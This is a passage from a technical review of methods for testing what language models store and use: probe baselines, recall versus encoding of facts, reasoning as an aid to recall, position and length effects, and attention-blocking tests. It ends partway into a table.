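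Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents selectivity as a baseline for judging probes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measure selectivity for 12 properties at 19 stages of training in two models. For properties that depend on a pair of words, they assign a random value to each pair. This method controls for memorisation, but not for a classifier's ability to read a property from the prompt or infer it from something else.

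### Baselines that use the prompt and the choice

A text-only baseline matters most when a tester claims that the model has worked something out. A word search can always find "seal" in the pump report, so no probe can do better, but a probe is still useful because it shows whether the finding reached the last position. If a tester claims that an internal state represents whether an errand needs the car, the probe should outperform a classifier that sees only the words of the question.

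Sion's study used several such baselines. Each prompt described two branching routes with rewards at the end, and the model answered A or B. The probe had to pick the second stop on the rejected route from six candidates. Sion had planned to use the last stop, but in all 300 pilot prompts that was the stop with the lowest reward printed in the text. In the final test, the probe had to be right about both prompts in a related pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while guessing would succeed on about 2.8%. A classifier given the model's answer and a few features of the text succeeded on 19.5%.

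A different version of the probe did much better on development data, getting both answers right in 69% of pairs. But each prompt had only two stops at that depth, one on each route. A control that identified the stop on the chosen route and then selected the other succeeded on 82% of pairs. The probe could therefore have found the rejected stop by elimination, using only information about the chosen route.

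Sion removed this shortcut with new pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model's choice and the candidate stops are the same, but a different stop leads to the reward on the rejected route. A rule that uses only the choice and the candidates must give the same answer for both prompts, so it can be right at most half the time. A probe that beats 50% must be using something else, but that could be a trace of the changed wording, so success would not show that the model had computed where the rejected route leads.

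### Information the model never needed

A probe can pass all these controls and still read a property that the model does not need for its task. To create this situation, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

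They then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences, using different relevant words in the training and test sets to prevent memorisation. For one type of network, the probe scored 82.8% when the network had been trained on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed ones, where chance is 50%. Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the scores dropped to 63.1% and 63.8%, which were still above chance and almost equal.

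The past-tense set may have included a few present-tense examples, because the automatic method for labelling tense agreed with an existing benchmark on only 89% of sentences. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. The task was to determine whether two strings of a's and b's started with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected which strings contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

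These networks are older and simpler than current language models, but the reason for the result applies to both. Training rewards a network for right answers, and if the network has spare capacity, nothing forces it to discard input information that it doesn't need for those answers.

### Truth or recall

A probe can also detect something other than the property in its labels. Several research groups have trained probes to separate a model's correct answers from its errors, and some have concluded that internal states encode whether an answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. If a model has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago", it can correctly answer "Chicago" when completing a sentence about where he studied, but the same association can lead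 it to give Chicago as his birthplace. If both answers come from the same process, the model's internal states may be similar in the two cases.

To test this, they gave two models 12,293 incomplete statements of fact. One of them, Llama-3-8B, completed 3,506 correctly. They then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They called an error *associated* if its prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, which was true of 1,406 of Llama-3-8B's errors. The other 7,381 were *unassociated*, closer to guesses about a subject the model barely knew. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B.

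| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The number of page views for a subject, which requires no access to the model, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A high score on such errors is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects truth.

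By design, the sorting method makes associated errors resemble correct answers in one way, since both depend heavily on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that corrupting the states at the subject and at the last token also affected the two groups similarly. The probes' scores of 0.65 and 0.69 are still above chance, so a weak signal separates associated errors from correct answers. Training the model to act on this difference was also hard. After training to refuse associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones, while the same training on unassociated errors led it to refuse 82%.

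*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) reported an earlier, more optimistic result that is compatible with this account. It labelled a question "known" if all of a model's sampled answers were right and "unknown" if all were wrong, and linear probes predicted the label accurately. This is evidence that the internal states reflect whether the model has the knowledge, but not that they mark a particular confident answer as false.

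Researchers who report hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model holds but does not state, have a partial defence against this criticism. They use internal states to score several candidate answers to the same question. The subject is the same for every candidate, so its familiarity alone can't explain why the right answer scores higher. An association between the subject and the answer still could. For example, ranking Honolulu above a random city as Obama's birthplace may require only a link between "Obama" and "Honolulu". Ranking it above Chicago, which is also closely associated with Obama, is much better evidence that the states distinguish the true answer from one that is merely associated with him.

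### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that this probe did not find the property at this layer and position. The property may be elsewhere, in a form the probe can't read, or too weak to detect with the available data. A positive control helps narrow down the cause by applying the same method to information that should be present. Sion's original probe failed this check badly, since it could not reliably identify even stops that the prompt explicitly named. Simpler linear probes read the model's choice from the internal states with 97–100% accuracy, so the states did contain readable information, and the method for matching them to stop names was at fault.

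On the new pairs, Sion required the probe to name the first stop on the chosen route at least 80% of the time before counting its result for the rejected route. The first attempt reached only 40%, so Sion treated its score of 47.9% on the rejected route as inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, the probe passed the check with 88.6%, but its score on the rejected route was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from chance. This failure is more informative than the first, but it does not rule out a small effect. Sion estimated that a further test with about 600 new groups of prompts would have only a 35% chance of detecting an advantage of 2 points.

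The failure also depended on how the prompts presented the information. The score rose to 70.3% when the lines that differed between the two prompts came before the candidate stops, so that the states at those stops could reflect the differences.

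## Testing whether stored facts can be recalled

The pump report was supplied information, so the tester knew that the model had received it. With stored information, the tester often doesn't know whether the model has it. If a model can't name the bassist who helped found the Scottish band Love and Money, it may never have learned the name, or it may have learned it but be unable to recall it when asked. More training data or a larger model might fix the first problem, while the second calls for a better way to retrieve what the model has already learned.

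### Memorised text that cannot answer questions

A tester who controls the training data can be certain that a model has stored a fact. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and a six-sentence biography that gave a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and finally asked them about the other half.

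With one biography per person, the models memorised the text. Given a biography up to the point where a fact began, they predicted the first token of the fact more than 99% of the time. They also learned to answer the training questions almost perfectly. But they averaged only 9.7% accuracy on questions about the other half of the people. A larger model and more passes over the data did not solve the problem, but giving each person five biographies with different wording and sentence order raised accuracy to 96.6%.

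Probes showed why a model trained on one biography per person could rarely answer questions about most of the facts. A probe could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding sentences together rather than to the person, and a question supplies only the person's name. The model could often produce the date of birth when asked (33%), but no other fact, because the date always came straight after the name. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, a probe could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

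*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same design so that no fact follows from any other, so a model can't reach the right answer by reasoning. The models were small and trained on very uniform text, so the 9.7% doesn't indicate how often a chat assistant fails in this way. But the experiment shows that a model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer a simple question about it.

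### From the source text to the question

Testers rarely know exactly what a commercial model was trained on. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, since developers are very likely to include it. The paper's benchmark, WikiProfile, has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts.

1. Cut a Wikipedia passage just before a name, date or other detail that the earlier text does not give away. One passage explains that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money with a bassist, and it stops before "Bobby Paterson".
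2. Test storage with two prompts that resemble the source. One is the cut passage, for the model to continue. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist.
3. Test recall with four questions that leave out the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reversed questions name Paterson and ask for the band. Each pair has one question in the passage's wording and one in everyday language.
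4. Sample eight responses to each prompt and have another model grade them. With c correct and i incorrect responses, the prompt's score is c / (c + i), so responses that are only partly right or can't be graded don't count. The model passes if the score is above 0.5.
5. Repeat the four questions with reasoning, which means that the model writes intermediate text before it answers. The storage prompts never allow reasoning, because the model might then work out a fact that it had not stored.

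A fact counts as *encoded*, meaning stored, if the model passes at least one of the two storage prompts. It counts as *known* if the model passes all four questions. (The other four questions are multiple-choice versions.)

The test for storage requires success on only some prompts because a single success with a source-like prompt is evidence that the model stored the fact, while a failure may only mean that it continued the passage in another sensible way. Success on all prompts is required in the test for knowledge because knowledge should not depend on wording, and someone who knows who founded a band can answer however the question is phrased.

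However, the combination widens the gap between the two results. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any prompt, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, even though the questions were no harder than the storage prompts. In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is probably smaller. The reversed questions also widen the gap. Without reasoning, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but it knew only about 65% of them.

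Each fact is given one of five profiles based on the results. The table shows which results would give the Love and Money fact each profile, and what share of all facts had that profile in GPT-5.

| Profile | Storage prompts | Four questions without reasoning | Four questions with reasoning | Share in GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | At least one elicits "Bobby Paterson" | Passes all | Not needed | 61.6% |
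| Recall with reasoning | At least one elicits "Bobby Paterson" | Fails at least one | Passes all | 21.5% |
| Recall failure | At least one elicits "Bobby Paterson" | Fails at least one | Fails at least one | 12.2% |
| Inference without encoding | Neither elicits it | Fails at least one | Passes all | 0.8% |
| Encoding failure | Neither elicits it | Fails at least one | Fails at least one | 4.0% |

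Suppose a model completes the passage and names Paterson in reply to both direct questions, but can't name the band when asked about Paterson. Under this definition, it does not know the fact. If it can name the band with reasoning, its profile is recall with reasoning. Otherwise, its profile is recall failure.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models. Two of the strongest, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall some facts that they had encoded, amounting to 26% and 34% of all the facts. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of such facts.

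They also conclude that larger models mainly store more facts and do not necessarily recall them better, but in the Gemma3 family recall improved a great deal with size too. Direct recall rose from about 6% of the facts encoded by the smallest model to 47% of those encoded by the largest. As a share of all facts, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, but a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall.

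A model might also guess the answer from a source-like prompt. The test would then count the fact as encoded and, if the model failed the bare questions, as a recall failure, even though the model never stored it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude passages with guessable endings. The smallest Gemma3 model passed a storage prompt for only 14% of the facts, and it may have stored some of those, so fluency alone is not enough to guess the answer from most of the passages. A stronger model can make better guesses, though. Passages about events after a model's training ended would measure guessing directly, because the model could complete them only by guessing or inference.

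### Rare facts and reversed questions

The recall failures were concentrated in two areas, one of which was rare facts. Calderon and colleagues took these from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages and compared them with popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. The gap in recall was about four times the gap in encoding, although earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage.

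Some of that contrast could come from the "some" and "all" rules. A model might pass any prompt about a popular fact 93% of the time and any prompt about a rare one 77% of the time, again independently. It would then encode about 99.5% of the popular facts and 95% of the rare ones, but know 75% and 35%. The gap in recall would be about eight times the gap in encoding, even though rarity lowered the pass rate equally for storage prompts and questions. Comparing one storage prompt with one direct question about the same fact would be fairer, since the answer is the same and only the context differs.

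Twelve of the 13 models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both direct questions for 82.9% of its encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74%. Berglund and colleagues had documented this pattern, the *reversal curse*, in 2024, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. The wording of the questions seemed to matter much less than their direction. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 comparisons between source-like and everyday phrasings.

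The disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. With four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have linked the two names in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

But multiple choice tests recognition, which is easier than recall. An open question requires the model to produce "Love and Money", while the multiple-choice version puts the name in the prompt. Blind guessing would get more than half of eight answers right only about 3% of the time, but a model can improve its odds by eliminating options. In this example, the question itself rules out Friends Again. A model could also check whether Paterson fitted each band on the list, even if training had linked "Love and Money" to "Bobby Paterson" only in that order. Success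 would then show that the model had stored the fact, but not that it had any link from Paterson to the band.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning helped most where recall without reasoning was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. For Gemini-3-Pro, the gain was 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. This is surprising, because naming a band's bassist doesn't seem to require intermediate steps.

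With reasoning, the models trained for it became more consistent, getting nearly all of their answers right on more questions. If reasoning had only made their answers more varied, a right one might have turned up more often, but the models would not have become more consistent. The larger Gemma3 models had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. They gave at least one right answer more often but became less consistent, so variety may explain much of their gain.

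The possibility that the models infer the answer is harder to rule out. A model that had never stored where the band Oasis first played might guess the Boardwalk because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands performed. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps recall. But as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that lacks one fact about a band may also lack the related facts it would need to infer the answer.

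In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied what reasoning text contributes, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, in some cases almost doubling it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit measurably more than simple ones, but there were too few complex questions to rule out a difference.

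They then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra tokens themselves helped, presumably by giving the network more computation before answering. The filler contained no argument, so this part of the gain did not depend on written inference, though the network could still have combined facts internally. On the first set, performance declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

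Real reasoning still did better than filler. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This worked considerably better than filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly if it had a list of the other nine kings, but named the seventh king if it had only filler. This case is partly elimination, because the list narrows down the answer, but the model still had to recall the missing name.

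False facts that the model generates while reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

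A model that fails to recall a fact under WikiProfile's test conditions might therefore succeed with a different kind of reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default reason in the way that works best for recall, and that further training with rewards for correct answers can improve their recall.

### Scoring answers from internal states

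The behavioural method can find a fact only if some prompt elicits it. Another approach is to give the model candidate answers and test whether its internal states separate the right ones from the wrong ones. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, had another model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was not among them.

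They then scored every candidate in several ways. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, another adjusts this for the answer's length, and a third is the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which reads the state that the model computes after processing the question and the candidate together. For each question and each type of score,

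K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be chance.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows the scores of Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs.

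| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

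The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks the two Volvo answers highest. K measures only the order of the candidates. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being right, so it would reject every candidate if used as a yes/no classifier.

The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 compared with 0.50), with a range from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. A better external score could shrink the gap, and a better probe could widen it.

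For 7.2% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was right and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. A user who samples many answers and lets the probe choose gains less because the right answer may never be sampled. This method raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 32.0% when the reference answer was always included among the candidates.

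These results are again about recognition. The probe reads a state the model computed after receiving "Volvo Buses" as input, so a high score shows that the model can recognize that a supplied answer matches the question. The score doesn't show that the name was in the internal states when the model had processed only the question. This makes it less puzzling that a model can rank an answer first and never produce it.

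The probe may also add knowledge, since Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions with graded answers. They removed any training question that appeared in the test. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. They trained the probe on questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. This was meant to teach the probe to compare answers rather than to detect subjects the model knows well. A linear probe trained this way is very unlikely to have memorised who makes the B58.

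The probe could still have learned a general rule, such as that a product's name often contains its maker's name. That rule alone would rank both Volvo answers above the other four. Gekhman and colleagues excluded questions that contain the full reference answer, but this filter misses the Volvo question because "Volvo B58" contains only the first word of "Volvo Buses". A text-only baseline trained on the same questions and answers would show how well such rules work. The external scores had no such training, so a scorer trained on the model's logits would also be a fairer comparison for the probe. It might close much of the gap between the external scores and the probe.

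## Testing whether information in the prompt reaches the answer

Information in the prompt has to move from the words that state it to the position where the model predicts its answer. Suppose page 12 of a 40-page maintenance file contains the sentence "The inspection found a worn seal", and a question about the cause of the failure comes at the end. The word "seal" is the earliest position where the model can represent the whole finding. Attention then has to move the finding to the last position of the prompt, thousands of tokens later.

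The finding can move to the last position directly or in stages. For example, it might move to the word "failure" in the question at layer 12, and from there to the last position at layer 18. Each stage takes at least one layer, so a finding that starts moving late may not reach the last position by the final layer. If the model writes before answering, each new token adds another position that can receive information from the file.

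A finding in the file can fail to determine the answer for several reasons:

- The model does not find it. No later position draws on the sentence, perhaps because similar sentences receive the attention instead.
- The model finds it but does not carry it forward. The finding reaches the words of the question but never the last position, or it gets there too late to affect the answer.
- The model carries it forward but does not combine it with other facts. If the user asks whether the pump can run today, the answer also depends on whether the stock list in the file includes a new seal.
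- Stored knowledge overrules it. The model has learned that filters cause most failures in such pumps, and this favours "filter" more strongly than the file favours "seal".

Different causes can produce the same wrong answer. Testers narrow down the cause by changing the prompt and then, if they have the model's weights, by blocking attention.

### Moving the sentence

The first test moves the sentence to different places in the file and leaves everything else unchanged, including the question at the end. If the margin for "seal" depends on where the sentence is, the model can do the task, but the finding doesn't always reach the answer. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models answered best when the relevant document came first or last in the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle. This effect became known as "lost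 in the middle".

Large models now show much smaller effects on this kind of test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with sets of 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. That document came first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of 2.7 points in English and 6.2 in Arabic. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less with position when it reasoned before answering.

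Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the best of five scores is almost always higher than the worst. Suppose moving the document between any two positions switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, but no position was better than another. With 500 questions, as in this study, the expected gap between the best and worst scores would still be about 1.6 points. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers picked the other 19 documents at random and few would have resembled the right one.

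Position matters much more when the surrounding text is similar to the relevant information. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long prompt and filled the rest with other maths problems. The table shows the accuracy of four recent models with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Among solved problems: end | Among solved problems: middle | Among unsolved problems: end | Among unsolved problems: middle | Among unsolved problems: middle and end |
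|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 68% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 98% | 78% | 98% |

This test moves the whole problem, including the question, among dozens of other unsolved problems, so a model may fail because it answers the wrong problem rather than because it loses track of evidence. In five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference between questions could explain part of the effect. They also used only 50 problems per condition, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

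Position effects also vary in size and shape with the model, prompt length and task. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot separate a model's bias towards certain positions from task difficulty. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that deep transformers give the middle of a prompt little influence even before training, and reports that the imbalance grew over the first 100 training steps. GPT-5.2's small gap suggests that full training can largely overcome such a bias, at least when the other documents are easy to rule out.

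A model can still use information in the middle of a long prompt, even if its accuracy is lower there. For this reason, *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) criticises the inference that lower accuracy makes the middle the right part to cut. In the pump example, the finding might move the margin by 3.5 when it is on the first page and by 1.2 when it is on page 12, which would mean that the model uses it in both places.

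### Knowing the place without giving the answer

For *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024), Lu, Gao and colleagues also looked for the missing information in the models' internal states. They gave models 100 random keys, each with a random value, and asked for the value of one key. They then trained a linear probe at each layer to identify which of the 100 pairs the question was about, using only the state at the last position. At the best layer, the probe was almost always right, even when the model gave the wrong value. The researchers called this gap between the best probe and the model's answers "know but don't tell", and they also found a gap in a similar test with 30 documents.

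But the probe predicted the pair's place in the list, while the model had to produce the pair's value. A state can indicate that the answer is in pair 57 without containing that pair's value. The result is therefore evidence that the model had located the pair by the last position, but it doesn't show that the value was also present there. Lu and colleagues similarly note that knowing a document's location is different from being able to cite from it.

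They also found that the later the layer at which the probe worked best for a given position, the less often the model answered correctly. This fits the idea that a fact can arrive too late for the model to use it. But this is only a correlation, and some other difficulty with a position could cause both the delay and the errors.

### Varying the length

Lengthening the prompt without changing its relevant content tests whether other text gets in the way. One reason to expect trouble is that attention weights have to add up to 1. Suppose the score for "seal" is higher than the score for every other token by s. Its weight among n tokens is then

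e^s / (e^s + n − 1).

With s = 5, the weight is 60% among 100 tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep it at 60%, s would have to rise to about 9.6. This only illustrates the problem, because real attention scores are less uniform and a model has many attention heads (parts of a layer that each compute their own weights).

Du and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B could recite a problem but failed to solve it, also gave the model an even simpler task, in which it received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. With about 7,000 tokens of essays between the values and the question, its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its score for exact recitation fell by only 8%. Reciting a list in order doesn't require looking up three variables by name, so the model may still have lost some accuracy because it failed to find the right values.

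A longer prompt usually also puts more distance between the evidence and the question. To test the effect of length separately, Du and colleagues put 30,000 spaces before the evidence and kept the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B. Blank space can be unusually harmful, and so can filler hidden from attention. On a coding test, Llama's score fell by 50% with hidden filler and by 19.4% with visible spaces.

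In another experiment, Mistral first copied out the relevant text, then solved the problem from that copy in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could find the text and could often solve the problem, but it did much worse when it had to do both in one long prompt.

These were small models from 2024, and the larger commercial models that Du and colleagues tested lost less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's score on maths problems fell by 7.0%, while Gemini 2.0's rose by 6.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the four recent models scored between 94% and 100% on maths problems placed at the end of 64,000 tokens that included many solved problems. Length alone therefore seems to do little harm to recent models when the problem is easy and comes last. It could still lower scores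 on harder tasks, or when the evidence is far from the question.

### Asking for the fact, then for a decision

The next step is to ask for the fact on its own ("What did the inspection find?") and then for a decision that depends on it ("Can the pump run today?"). If the model cannot state the finding, it probably did not locate it in the prompt or did not carry it forward to the answer. If it states the finding but makes the wrong decision, it may have failed to combine the finding with the stock list.

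*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) applied this comparison to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each image showed two to eight cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatibility with other items. The model had to choose three items (two if there were only two cards) that stayed within the budgets and a limit on types, included a required colour and were all compatible. Each puzzle had exactly one valid answer, and there were 400 puzzles for each number of cards.

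Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly when shown them one at a time. With eight cards in one image, it answered every question about the individual cards correctly in 90.5% of puzzles but chose a valid set in only 5.75%. Guessing among the 56 possible sets would succeed in 1.8%. In the 362 puzzles where it read every card correctly, it chose a valid set in 5.80%, so misreading cards cannot explain most of the failures. Larger models did better but still failed most of the time. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly in isolation but solved only 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles, or 33.50% when given the same facts as text.

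A model might be able to read the cards but not find the ones it needs when it has to choose several. To check this, Dai and colleagues described the three correct items and asked four of the models to name them. Accuracy ranged from 65.75% to 97.50%, compared with 5.75% to 12.50% when the models had to choose the items themselves. Most of these models therefore had little trouble locating items.

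They then tested the requirements separately. With eight cards, Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeded 95.25% of the time when only colour and type mattered, 49.50% when only the budgets mattered, and 29.75% when only compatibility mattered. It succeeded 13.25% of the time when all the requirements applied. Multiplying the three separate rates gives 14%, so difficulty with the individual requirements, rather than difficulty combining them, might explain most of the joint failure. The comparison is rough because a puzzle with fewer requirements has more valid answers.

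In a second task, four models read every connection in a set of road-like networks correctly when shown one at a time. But their accuracy at finding the route with the lowest total weight fell from at least 94% with four connections to between 13.25% and 42.50% with sixteen, although the route always had three steps. In both tasks, a correct reply about a single fact doesn't guarantee that the model represented that fact while making the decision.

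### Blocking attention to the sentence

A tester with access to the model's weights can trace how the finding reaches the answer by blocking attention from chosen positions to the sentence that states it. At those positions, the tester sets the attention scores for the sentence's tokens to minus infinity before the softmax function turns scores into attention weights. The sentence's tokens then get zero weight, and the weights on the other tokens grow so that the total is still 1. The sentence stays in the prompt, so the prompt's length and the positions of the other words do not change.

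The procedure for the pump file could be as follows.

1. Measure the margin for "seal" over "filter" with the original sentence and with the swapped one, using wordings with the same number of tokens. Suppose the swap moves the margin by 3.5.
2. Block every later position from drawing on the sentence, at every layer. If the two versions differ nowhere else, they must now give the same margin. Any remaining difference means that the block has a gap.
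3. Block only the last position. If the swap still moves the margin by 2.8, most of the effect can travel through other positions.
4. Block smaller ranges of layers to find out when the information leaves the sentence.
5. Block an equally long sentence with no bearing on the answer, to measure how much the intervention disturbs the model in general.

The effects of separate blocks need not add up, because the finding may travel by several routes, and one route can make up for the loss of another. Blocking only the upper layers may also change nothing if the lower layers have already passed the finding to later words.

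Dai and colleagues traced a similar route by replacing internal states. They took puzzles that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had solved and edited one of the wrong items to look attractive, which led the model to a wrong answer. They then reran the edited puzzle with states copied from the original or, as a control, from an unrelated puzzle. In puzzles with four cards, replacing the states at the image's positions in the first layer produced valid answers 96 percentage points more often than the control, while replacing those at the text's positions did not help. By the 25th of the model's 36 layers, the advantage was about 37 points for the image positions, 36 for the text positions and 88 for both together.

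We would expect this if information from the image had moved into the text positions by then. At the 28th layer, replacing the states at every position in the prompt restored only 3% of the answers, probably because the positions where the model writes its answer already contained information from the edited puzzle.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

If the prompt and the model's stored knowledge agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model relied on. A conflict test uses a prompt that contradicts the stored knowledge. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Newport County, a football club based in Newport, Wales. The tester first asks where the club has its headquarters, to check that the model has stored the right answer. The tester then adds a passage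 that says the headquarters are in Ankara and asks again.

If the model now answers "Ankara", the passage reached the answer and outweighed the stored fact. If it still answers "Newport", the passage may not have reached the answer, or its effect may have been too small to outweigh the stored fact. The margin helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose the margin for "Ankara" over "Newport" is −6 with a neutral passage about the club and −1 with the false one. The false passage raised the margin by 5, so the model used it, but not enough to change the answer. If the margin had stayed at −6, there would be no sign that the passage influenced the choice.

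A model could also answer "Ankara" by copying the only city in the passage. Sun and colleagues include passages about unrelated subjects, such as one that places a wrestling company's headquarters in Santiago. A model that answers "Santiago" when asked about Newport County has copied a city from the text without connecting it to the right subject.

The false fact should also be plausible. A model may reasonably keep the answer "Newport" because a Welsh football club is unlikely to have its headquarters in Turkey, so a move to a nearby town would be a fairer test.

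### Identifying the passage behind an answer

When a prompt contains several passages that could support an answer, a user may want to know which one the model relied on. Several methods score each token in the prompt for importance, but the scores are usually hard to check. Sun and colleagues made them checkable by using passages that contradict each other. If one passage places a club in Ankara and another places it in Calgary, the answer shows which passage the model used. They tested four methods on five models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and measured how much the top five scores reduced uncertainty about which passage the answer came from.

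| Method | How it scores a token | Uncertainty removed: passage or memory | Uncertainty removed: which of two passages | Passage favoured in long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
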